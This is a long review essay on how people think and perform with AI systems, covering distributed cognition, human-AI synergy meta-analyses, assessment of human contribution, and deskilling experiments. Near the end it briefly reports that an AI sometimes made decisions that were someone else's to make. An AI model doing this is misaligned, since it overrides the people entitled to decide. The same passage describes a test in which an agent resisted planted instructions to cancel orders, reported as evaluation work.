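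The errors a checker can catch also depend on what it is given. A model that receives only the finished table can look for implausible numbers, but 120 children is as plausible as 96. The same model can do more if it receives the paper. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes an attempt to extract 12 rows of results from a cancer trial with a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight rows contained errors and two were missing. A system that had the same model propose values and then correct them against the paper got the whole table right. This is only one example, but it fits Hutchins's view that performance depends on how the parts of a system work together.

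The order of the work can also matter. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), people extracted all the data first, GPT-4 then checked it, and a person settled any disagreements. The researchers chose this order to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Someone who has already seen "120" in a cell may look for 120 in the paper, find it and move on. But with this order people have to do all the extraction themselves, which is the work the researcher with forty papers hoped to avoid.

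### Misunderstandings and who repairs them

The model may enter 120 because the request asked for "the number of children" without saying which number. People working together often catch this kind of misunderstanding as they go. For example, a pilot repeats a speed aloud so that the other pilot can object. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan use the term grounding for the process by which people make sure they understand each other well enough for what they are doing. Finding and correcting a misunderstanding is called repair.

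For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners about grounding and repair with language models. They distinguish three ways of working. In one-shot assistance, the user makes a request, gets a result and corrects it afterwards, which is fine for a summary or routine code. In weak collaboration, the user and the model go back and forth, but the user has to work out what went wrong and supply any missing assumptions. In grounded collaboration, the system helps to make its assumptions explicit and keep track of the task, so the user has less to repair.

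Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a long exchange can look like a partnership while the user does nearly all the repair. They suggest judging a collaboration by who does the repair. The people they interviewed tried to reduce the amount of repair they had to do by narrowing the task, asking the system to restate its assumptions, and making it easy to undo or revise its work.

The researcher could start with five papers, ask the model to define each column before filling it in, and keep the original table so that she can undo a bad revision. If a definition reads "all children who enrolled", she can correct it before it affects forty rows. But the model writes the definition too, and the cells it fills in later may not follow it, just as a pilot can repeat a speed correctly and still set the marker wrongly.

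The interviews are a good source of ideas about why working with AI can be frustrating, but they do not show how often the problem occurs or how much each remedy helps. All 16 interviewees worked at large technology companies on systems that used language models, and the study relied on their accounts without measuring their work.

### Building AI into the working environment

Another way to reduce misunderstandings might be to stop treating AI as someone to talk to. *Channels and Substrates* (Elmqvist, Ritsos and Butcher, 2026) uses distributed cognition to describe how people analyse data with several screens, headsets and other devices. Like Hutchins, it follows information across each boundary. A spoken command, for example, starts as an intention, becomes speech, travels through the air to a microphone, and then reaches software that recognises the words. Noise or a recognition error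 can corrupt it.

Elmqvist and colleagues think designers too often insert AI into a workflow as a separate, autonomous agent. They propose building it into instruments and displays people already use, so that intelligence comes from the interaction among people, tools and surroundings. They point out that context is crucial to both language models and people, but much of people's context is physical, such as papers on a table or a colleague standing nearby.

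For the researcher, this might mean a table that highlights the relevant sentence in a paper whenever she selects a cell, and marks cells where two extractions disagree. She could then check a number at a glance, much as a pilot does, without asking for evidence in a chat. The marked disagreements would also give her something like the navigators' triangle.

Elmqvist and colleagues tested their framework by reanalysing existing systems, and have not yet used it to design a new one. They offer their remarks on AI as a suggestion for future work. A possible drawback of the approach is that people may not notice that a display has already selected what they see, whereas they know when they are consulting a chatbot.

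### System 0

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding System 0, an artificial layer that processes information before either kind of thinking begins. Giuseppe Riva, one of the paper's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM (*Can AI Expand the Human Mind*) that he came to the idea when he and a colleague were looking for a restaurant in Los Angeles and Google Maps showed them very different lists. Each of them was choosing from options that the software had selected based on their past behaviour.

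*Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) defends System 0 against two rival ideas. Shaw and Nave describe AI as "System 3", an outside reasoner that people consult and whose answers they often adopt without scrutiny. *Before You Think* replies that this is nothing new, since people also defer to confident doctors. But a doctor does not filter what people see all day, before they have thought of a question. Branda's "Thinkframes" treats AI as an environment that shapes how whole populations interpret things. *Before You Think* argues that this overlooks how closely AI can adapt to each individual.

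"Cognitive colonization" is a proposed risk of AI systems, which could bring in aims that users would not endorse, such as keeping them engaged for as long as possible. Users who mistake the system's results for their own judgement would not notice an outside influence to resist. The idea is still theoretical, and researchers have yet to isolate the effect in experiments.

Not all AI counts as System 0 on this account. It is a matter of degree that depends on how far a system adapts to the user, how much the user trusts and relies on it, and whether it shapes what the user sees before they deliberate. The researcher's findings table is a poor example, because she asked for it and knows where it came from. Her folder of forty papers may be a better example, because if a personalised search engine ranked the papers, she may never have seen another one that would have changed her mind.

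Researchers who spoke to Communications of the ACM disagreed about whether System 0 amounts to a new part of the mind. Elizabeth Churchill, who studies human-computer interaction, liked the idea and compared System 0 to hunger or pain, which can affect a decision before any thinking starts. The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson preferred the name "System Beta", to make clear that the process happens outside human cognition. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger suggested imagining the mind without the system. He thought people without System 2 would have a fundamentally different kind of mind, but doubted that people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do.

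The term "System 0" also has no settled boundary. *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) bases System 0 directly on distributed cognition and counts all external supports for thinking as part of it, even media in general. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues exclude newspapers and television because these media do not adapt to each user. In *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), Riva, La Rocca and colleagues mention System 0 but state that their argument does not depend on it.

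Hutchins's approach can account for the restaurant lists without adding a system to the mind, because a trace can start earlier and include the software's selection. The people who drew the navigators' chart also chose what to put on it long before the ship arrived, but everyone with a copy saw the same landmarks. Riva and his colleague learned that their lists differed only because they compared phones. Personalisation can therefore remove a check that a shared artefact provides.

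### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's "midtended" cognition covers a different case, in which AI contributes to something while a person is still making it. They begin with someone at a conference who wants to say that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing is too difficult, but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence, expressing an opinion they already held.

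Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo define midtention as a generative system's contributions becoming part of a person's intentional creation of something, while the person keeps some sense of being its author. They describe two dimensions of it. Width is how much context the system uses, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written. Depth is how finely the system's contributions interlock with the person's, from whole works through sentences and words down to bodily movements. By this standard, a researcher who asks a model for a complete table is having a conversation, because she waits for the result and then responds. If software suggests the next few words as she writes her conclusion, and she accepts some and changes others, that is much closer to midtention.

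The best argument for the new concept is that older accounts of extended thinking assumed that only the person actively shapes the result. Potters discover a form by working with clay, but the clay doesn't anticipate what they want. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself, using the history of pottery and the potter's own earlier work. They also discuss a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's strokes. The racket may feel completely natural to use. Under the older accounts, that would be a sign that the player is in control, but the racket partly controls the strokes. They argue that theories of how people think together don't quite fit either, because an AI system has no purposes of its own.

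One objection is that people already do this with each other, as the conference example shows. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept this, mentioning jazz musicians who improvise together, and claim only that the concept fits AI particularly well. A more serious difficulty is that the definition relies on a sense of authorship. They acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion because it is what they meant, because they are lazy, or because they fear their own words would be worse. Someone may feel equally like the author in all three cases. The definition also requires the AI's contribution to be a constitutive part of the person's creative process, so the dispute about whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind applies here too.

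Others see less need for new terms. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that distributed cognition has always covered more than passive tools. It says AI takes part in thinking, in a functional sense, when its output changes the representations people use to make a decision, and that this doesn't require consciousness or intentions. Noller (2025) describes AI as a part of people's extended cognitive ecology that evolves along with them. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* also treats human-AI collaboration as a continuation of something people have always done.

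The existing terms are enough for the literature table because every step leaves text that someone can examine. Midtention is more useful for the written conclusion. A trace could record which words the software suggested and which the researcher kept, but not whether she already had the thought or acquired it by accepting the suggestion. An experiment could help by asking writers to note what they mean to say before they see any suggestions.

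### Hutchins's project in Paris

In May 2024 Hutchins spent a month at the Paris Institute for Advanced Study on a project called "Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence". Despite what the title might suggest, the project did not study AI as a new member of the crew.

Hutchins wanted to combine three ideas, according to Paris IAS's *Edwin Hutchins*. The first was to study what happens inside a person, what happens outside them and how the two interact, all at the same time. The second was to replace the classical account of the mind as manipulating symbols with a computational architecture based on generative AI. The third was to emphasise how culture shapes what happens both inside and outside a person. Paris IAS's *Distributed cognition and cognitive ethnography meet generative artificial intelligence*, which announced his talk, adds that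 none of these ideas is new but that nobody had yet combined them into a coherent view of human cognition.

Hutchins was therefore proposing generative AI as a model of the processes inside a navigator or pilot. This would fill a gap in his earlier work, which rejected the classical account of the mind but concentrated on charts, instruments and conversations. The proposal also recalls Rumelhart and his co-authors' idea that brains work by recognising patterns.

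We could learn whether the proposal is right without learning how to use AI on a ship's bridge. If a neural network given the same chart and bearings as experienced plotters made the same mistakes, that would be some evidence that it modelled their thinking well. It would also be a reason for caution about using the network to check their work, because its errors would be correlated with theirs.

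## How much better do people perform while they work with AI?

Following a number through a researcher's table can show where errors arise, but measuring whether a language model helps her requires comparing her work with and without it. Suppose a person working alone scores 60 out of 100 on a task, an AI working alone scores 80, and the person using the AI scores 75. The person has gained 15 points, which researchers call uplift or augmentation. But the AI alone scored 5 points higher than the two together. Synergy means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone, which here would require a score above 80.

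Salomon's effects with a technology are a form of uplift, the improvement over what a person does alone. He and his colleagues had little reason to ask about synergy, which requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the technology alone, because a word processor writes nothing by itself. Synergy matters now because an employer can sometimes choose between the pair and the AI alone. Where the law requires a physician to make the diagnosis, the employer doesn't have that choice, and uplift is the more useful measure.

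*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. Every worker became more accurate. But the AI alone was right 85 per cent of the time, and only 24.7 per cent of the workers beat it. That share fell to 18.5 per cent when a personnel specialist could see how much each worker had relied on the AI, presumably because some workers did not want to look dependent on it.

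### What 106 experiments found

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

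Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences would be about 6 points and 2 points. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because they found signs that experiments with large gains were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

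The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, although people still did better with the AI than without it, by 0.74. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate on both. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and the AI's advice raised this to 69 per cent, still below the AI's own 73. On identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI.

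Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but people may also have shared fewer of the AI's errors on the bird task than on the review task. That would have helped them catch its mistakes, as it does when one model checks another.

Results also varied by type of task. Combinations did worse than the better partner when people chose from fixed options (−0.27) and somewhat better when they created something (0.19), although the second result comes from only 34 of the 370 measurements and could be due to chance. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Hutchins's navigators divided their work this way, with one taking bearings and another plotting the ship's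 position. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about the division of labour that interested him most. It also leaves out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together, because it required a score for each working alone.

Riva and colleagues add that most of the AI systems in the meta-analysis were not generative. It is a good baseline for how people perform when software advises them on a choice, but a poor estimate of what they achieve with current language models.

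It may also be too pessimistic about advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers. They found that the typical experiment gave people about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no information about whether their answers were right, which left them little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. Synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.3) when people received both feedback and the AI's explanations, but was negative (g = −0.31) with explanations alone. The true value of the positive effect could be zero, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so some other difference between the experiments may explain the gap. Still, people using an unfamiliar AI for one session are in a very different position from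 Hutchins's crews, who had used their instruments for years.

### Customer support and advertising

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a firm that gave 5,172 customer-support agents an assistant based on a language model. The firm introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. According to Riva and colleagues, the assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average.

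The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30 per cent. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. This makes sense because the developers had trained the assistant on text from the firm's top performers. Its advice was based on how the best agents worked, so it was useful to new agents but the best agents mostly didn't need it.

When the assistant went down, agents kept part of their gains and lost the rest. The part they kept is what Salomon calls an effect of the technology, and it suggests that agents had learned some of the top performers' methods by using the assistant. The study covers one occupation at one firm, and support work may be unusually good for this kind of learning because agents see similar problems many times and can reuse answers that worked. The study compared agents with and without the assistant, so it measures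 uplift but not synergy.

A large uplift can also depend on what researchers count. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports experiments in which people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as reply. Productivity per worker was 50 per cent higher in the teams with AI, where only the person counted as a worker. If two people make four advertisements and a person with an AI makes three, the second team makes fewer in total but 50 per cent more per worker. That saves an employer money, but it does not mean that the AI was a better partner than a person. The teams with AI wrote better text but made worse images, and the two kinds of team's advertisements performed about equally well overall when they ran.

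### Ability alone and ability with AI

An average uplift does not show who works well with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. It used data that Chang and colleagues had collected from 667 people, who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. There were 396 questions, and different people answered the same question under different conditions, so the analysis could separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it.

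Their model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale on which 0 means a 50 per cent chance, 1 means about 73 per cent and 2 means about 88 per cent:

log-odds alone = θ − β

log-odds with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is a person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability with AI, β is the question's difficulty for someone working alone, and γ is the change in that difficulty when AI is available. Imagine that β and γ are both 0, Anna has a θ of 1 and a κ of 1.2, and Ben has a θ of 0 and a κ of 1.5. Working alone, Anna has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly and Ben has a 50 per cent chance. With AI, Anna's chance rises to 77 per cent and Ben's rises to 82 per cent, which puts him ahead of her.

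People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and Llama alone 39 per cent. Working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o by 24. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains over the person alone synergy, though most of this literature would call them uplift. The pairs also showed synergy in the stricter sense of beating the more accurate partner alone, since people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o and people with Llama beat people working alone. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better than if they had always adopted the more accurate partner's answer.

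Some of this gain might be possible without a person, by having the AI check its own answer, since a conversation gives it more than one attempt at a question. But people seem to get something from conversation that they don't get from advice alone. Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and its explanation but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it.

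Solo ability and ability with AI were related but distinct. The correlation between them was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability the researchers could measure more precisely. Even allowing for uncertainty in the higher figure, at least 38 per cent of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to solo ability. Higher solo ability still helped people when they had AI, but less than half as much as when they worked alone. Weaker performers gained most from AI, as they had in customer support, although strong performers on a multiple-choice test have less room to improve.

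Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends, best distinguished good collaborators. Riedl and Weidmann had language models score people's messages for signs of it, such as describing a diagram because the AI cannot see it. People who showed more of it performed better with AI but not reliably better alone. Each person also got better replies on the questions where they showed more of it, which is hard to explain by general experience with chatbots.

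A message that supplies a missing fact helps the AI whether or not the user was thinking about what the AI knew, so the scores may partly reflect good instructions. When Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length and readability, the association became stronger, but they accept that they have not shown causation. In their interpretation, people adapted to the AI while the AI did not adapt to them. That fits the interviews by Vishwarupe and colleagues, in which users did most of the work of repairing misunderstandings.

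### Skilled and unskilled users of AI agents

Most jobs are very different from answering multiple-choice questions. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 93 American workers through a freelancing site and gave them tasks from their own occupations, in which they had to produce work such as spreadsheets, reports and slides. They paired each worker at random with one of five AI agents from early 2026 and collected 386 working sessions. Two AI graders scored each product from 0 to 100.

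To separate the worker's contribution from the agent's, Shao and colleagues assumed that

score = agent's skill + worker's skill + chance.

Suppose worker 1 scores 80 with agent A and 70 with agent B, and worker 2 scores 60 with agent A. Agent A then appears to add 10 points more than agent B, and worker 1 appears to add 20 points more than worker 2. With enough overlapping pairs, the method can rank both workers and agents, but it assumes that a worker adds the same amount with every agent.

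Shao and colleagues also ran agents on the tasks without a worker. The top quarter of workers, with their agents, beat the same agent working alone in 74 per cent of comparisons. The bottom quarter did so in only 27 per cent, so in most cases the agent would have produced better work without them.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. As Riva and colleagues point out, the skill estimates come from the same results as the comparisons. A worker who had a few lucky sessions would get a high skill rating, and those sessions would then count as wins for skilled workers. Estimating skill from some sessions and counting wins in others would avoid this. The agents working alone also had instructions written by an AI researcher, so a worker with little experience of AI was partly competing with an expert's prompt.

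Workers who were more familiar with language models tended to be better collaborators, though the correlation was modest (0.30). Most of their attitudes to AI had no clear relation to their scores, and the number of messages they sent had almost none. Workers scored higher when they did more of the things that a published index treats as signs of skilled AI use. After the study, trust in agents had risen much more among the less skilled half than among the skilled half, so the workers who were least able to improve on an agent's work may also have become less inclined to question it.

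Google's Gemini CLI had the highest average score of the three agents that Shao and colleagues tested alone, but it ranked last of the five they tested with workers. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ranked first with workers, above Claude Code, which uses the same model but requires people to type into a terminal. This order is uncertain, because Claude Cowork stayed first in only 71 per cent of reruns with resampled data. But Riedl and Weidmann found something similar when they compared two models, as the gap between the models' scores shrank from 32 points alone to only about 6 when people used them.

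### Measuring the person's share

An employer who receives a good report may want to know what the employee contributed, which Salomon and colleagues called the analytic question. This is hard to tell from the report, because an AI might have written all of it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test whose first step is to find out how well someone could do by contributing almost nothing.

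Before using a task, the testers give it to the AI repeatedly and see how often the unedited reply would pass. They also try other strategies that take little effort, such as pasting in the task piece by piece. The pass rate of the best such strategy is the task's "AI floor". If c is the floor and F is the chance that a candidate can do the part that needs a person, then

chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F.

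If the AI alone passes a task half the time (a floor of 50 per cent), a candidate with a 40 per cent chance of doing the human part has a 70 per cent chance of passing. With a floor of 90 per cent, the candidate's chance is 94 per cent, so a pass gives almost no information about their ability. Even with a floor of 50 per cent, a test needs about three times as many tasks to measure people as precisely as it would with no floor. Testers also have to run the AI alone many times to establish that a floor is low. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is probably below 45 per cent, and it takes 29 to show that it is probably below 10 per cent.

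Candidates then do the task with the AI available, and markers judge the product regardless of whether the candidate or the AI wrote each sentence. After submitting the work, candidates answer questions about it without the AI. An answer counts as right if it correctly describes what the candidate submitted, even if the submission was wrong. This distinguishes candidates who made a mistake from those who don't know what they submitted.

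Peh and colleagues base the two stages on the distinction between "effects with" and "effects of" a technology. They acknowledge that the second stage is narrower than what Salomon had in mind, since it tests whether someone understands one piece of work a few minutes later. A candidate could pass it and still be unable to do the next task alone.

When candidates check an AI's draft, the test counts both the errors they catch and the correct statements they change. Otherwise a candidate could get full marks for catching errors by distrusting everything.

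So far the evidence for the test comes from simulations with a single model, and Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test commercially. In one trial, only one of 155 unedited AI replies reached the passing standard, but they had revised the tasks until the AI failed them. Of ten tasks that could not be passed by copying the AI's reply, only three resisted all the low-effort strategies they tried.

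### What people add as models improve

When a person has the last word on an AI's answers, the result depends on how many of its errors they correct and how many of its correct answers they spoil. If the AI's accuracy is a, and the person corrects a share h of its errors and spoils a share s of its correct answers, then

joint accuracy = a + h × (1 − a) − s × a.

Suppose someone corrects 40 per cent of an AI's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is 80 per cent accurate, they gain 8 points and lose 4, for a joint accuracy of 84 per cent. If the AI is 95 per cent accurate, they gain 2 points and lose nearly 5, for a joint accuracy of about 92 per cent, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone. They check just as well in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves them fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. In practice the remaining errors may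 also be harder to notice. This is a good reason to expect synergy to become rarer as AI becomes more accurate, on tasks with a right answer where people review everything the AI produces.

People can improve a decision without making the final choice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from medical professionals and AI systems gave more accurate results than either group produced alone, because the two made different errors. A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve such a combination if their errors differ enough from the AI's and their opinion gets a suitable weight.

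Even when people and AI together do better work than either would alone, the improvement may not justify the extra time and money. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents finished tasks 88.3 per cent faster than people and cost at least 90 per cent less. At that rate, an agent does an hour of human work in about seven minutes, so half an hour of human checking takes about four times as long as the agent's work. That much checking may be worthwhile for a contract but not for a first draft.

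The range of tasks that still need a person is changing quickly. In October 2026, Peh and colleagues tried many of the usual ways of making a task harder, and the current model they used still managed without help. It detected conflicting figures in all ten runs, got a multi-step calculation right in all five, and corrected every planted error when it also had the source document. An agent handling customer messages overnight did not follow fake instructions to cancel orders, even when its own instructions were just one line long.

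The AI did worse when something important happened after the candidate had pasted in the task, such as a new message arriving, or when the candidate had to choose between tools or stop an automated process. It also sometimes made a decision that was someone else's to make. Part of the person's advantage comes from having access to more information, and that part will shrink as companies connect AI systems to the same messages and files. Even on the tasks where information arrived late, some candidates could have passed by forwarding each new message to the AI.

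## What can people do after the AI is taken away?

If an airline removed the speed bugs (markers on the airspeed dial) from its cockpits, the crews would probably get worse at extending the flaps on time. They would have lost the markers that held the speeds, so the decline would not show that using the markers had damaged anyone's memory. Similarly, if someone scores 80 on a task with an AI and 50 without it, the 30-point drop shows how much the AI was contributing. The person may be as able as they were before using the AI, or more able.

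*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the loss of a useful resource from a change in the person. To find such a change, as with the pupil who used the writing program, researchers must compare people who practised with AI to similar people who practised without it. They usually decide at random who practises with AI, then test everyone without it.

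Suppose the AI users' scores drop from 80 to 50 when they lose the AI, and the people who practised without it score 55. Using the AI then lowered their scores by 5 points, not 30. If the gap has closed a month later, the AI users may have caught up, or the others may have forgotten what they learned.

### The school mathematics experiment

The best-known evidence of a loss comes from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. In each session, students practised mathematics problems and, minutes later, took an exam on similar problems without AI. Some classes practised without AI. Others practised with either GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, or GPT Tutor, which ran the same model but gave hints instead of solutions.

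Riva and colleagues report that GPT Base raised practice grades by 48 per cent and lowered exam grades by 17 per cent, compared with students who had no AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127 per cent with no detectable loss on the exam. The percentages are large partly because students without AI scored only about 30 marks out of 100. In marks, GPT Base added about 14 in practice and took away about 5 in the exam. GPT Tutor added 36 in practice and made almost no difference to the exam.

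Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the original data in 2026 and reproduced these differences, but found that the exam loss was much less certain than it had seemed. The data contain 2,848 results, each for one student in one session, but the original researchers had assigned whole classes to the three groups, and there were only 44 classes. Students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so a few weak classes could make GPT Base look harmful. The original analysis allowed for this with a standard correction that can understate the uncertainty when there are few classes.

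Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues used two stricter methods. Under both, if GPT Base had no effect, the chance of a difference as large as the exam loss would be about one in ten, compared with about one in fifty under the original correction. The plausible range for the effect runs from a loss of about 12 marks to a gain of 1.5. The estimate also depends on whether the analysis adjusts for teachers, because six of the 13 GPT Base classes had teachers with no class in either of the other groups. Without that adjustment, the estimated loss shrinks from 5 marks to 2.

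Most of the plausible range is still a loss, so the reanalysis gives no reason to think that unrestricted access was harmless. But it does show that the 17 per cent figure is too uncertain to quote as established fact. The exam advantage of GPT Tutor over GPT Base, also about 5 marks, is uncertain for the same reason.

The practice gains held in every check. However, GPT Tutor probably raised exam scores by 3 marks at most, although the same students had just scored 36 marks more in practice. The practice grades alone would have suggested far more learning than the exam showed.

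### Fractions, reading and giving up

Assigning individuals avoids the problem with classes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants had 15 fraction problems, starting with ones like 5/6 − 1/3 and getting harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group, which worked alone throughout, solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues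 treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The researchers noticed a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test with the AI but not without it. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group had probably lost more of its weakest members.

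The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fractions beforehand and basing the exclusions on that test. The control group also got a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the AI. The gap was now much smaller, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the final problems and the control group 77 per cent. The AI group still skipped slightly more problems, but this could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 per cent and the control group 89 per cent, and the AI group again skipped more.

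The loss therefore appears in two quite different tasks, though the first experiment probably exaggerated it. It is less clear what these people had lost. Ten or fifteen minutes with an AI can hardly have erased the fractions they learned at school. They had missed some practice that the control group got, and they may also have been less willing to try, since their pay did not depend on getting the answers right. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels slow. This effect might wear off within the hour or build up over months of use. We can't know which, because the experiments only tested people immediately after the AI was removed.

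### Never learning the skill

People can lose a skill they had or fail to acquire it in the first place. Riva and colleagues call these deskilling and never-skilling, terms they take from research on medical training. To show deskilling, researchers need to study people who were competent before they used AI, while showing never-skilling requires comparing learners who use AI with similar learners who had none.

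Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, explain why never-skilling might happen. They argue that people develop an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that the finished product preserves little of this process. Nobody learns to paint just by examining finished paintings. If a tool makes the attempts and revisions, the learner gets a good product but doesn't develop the ability to make another. The argument is theoretical and leaves open how much people can learn from explanations or worked examples, which a chatbot can also provide.

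Shen and Tamkin tested the idea with 52 experienced software developers who were learning to use a programming library (a collection of ready-made code). On a quiz afterwards, developers who had worked with an AI assistant scored about 50 per cent on average, compared with about 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. Since the library was new to all of them, the result is about acquiring a skill. Fan notes that the assistant did not make developers significantly faster either, so on average those who used it learned less without saving much time.

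Students who get code from an AI may not remember what they handed in. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 per cent of the 26 students who programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight after the session, compared with 48 per cent of the 29 who used ChatGPT. When the researchers asked again later, 41 per cent of the ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The students without AI had spent almost twice as long on one of the tasks, so they had more time to look at the code. A student could also remember a line without being able to write the next program, but those who worked without AI did better on the rest of the quiz too.

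Most of these tests came soon after the work. In the experiment with the longest delay, which Fan describes, Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a topic. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

### Students who learned more with AI

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 undergraduates into computer labs at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the labs allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account, while the rest allowed only ordinary resources such as Google and Wikipedia. Supervisors noted anyone who broke the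 rules.

Everyone then took a short test without any help. The students who could not use AI while studying answered 56 per cent of questions correctly, up from 31 per cent before they studied. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later, on a longer test with new questions, they were still 5.1 points ahead, so about three quarters of the gain remained. Their essays that week, which they wrote without AI, were also clearer and more relevant to the question.

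Only about two thirds of the students with access to ChatGPT used it. If access made no difference to the rest, the gain for those who used it was about 6.7 ÷ 0.67, or 10 points. The gain from access tended to be larger among students with better grades, so AI might widen the gap between strong and weak students even if it helps on average.

However, students with access to AI were also more likely to break the rules in the first test. According to a footnote in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, excluding rule-breakers gives a gain of 0.24 standard deviations if they are identified by supervisors, 0.15 if by the students' own reports, and 0.27 if by both. Cheating therefore doesn't fully explain the gain, but the true gain could be much smaller than the headline figure.

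How these students spent their time may help explain why AI helped them and not the people doing fractions. Students with AI studied for as long as the others, but they spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching for information. The test was about the topic, so ChatGPT took over some work that the test did not measure, which left students more time for work that it did measure. In the fraction experiments, the AI did exactly the work that the researchers later tested.

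An AI designed for teaching can do better still. Riva and colleagues describe a trial in which 194 physics undergraduates learned some material from an AI tutor and some in class. The classes used active learning, in which students work on problems instead of just listening, and the tutor followed the same principles. Students learned more from the tutor in less time. This is impressive because the tutor was compared with a good lesson, while most of the other experiments compared using AI with working alone.

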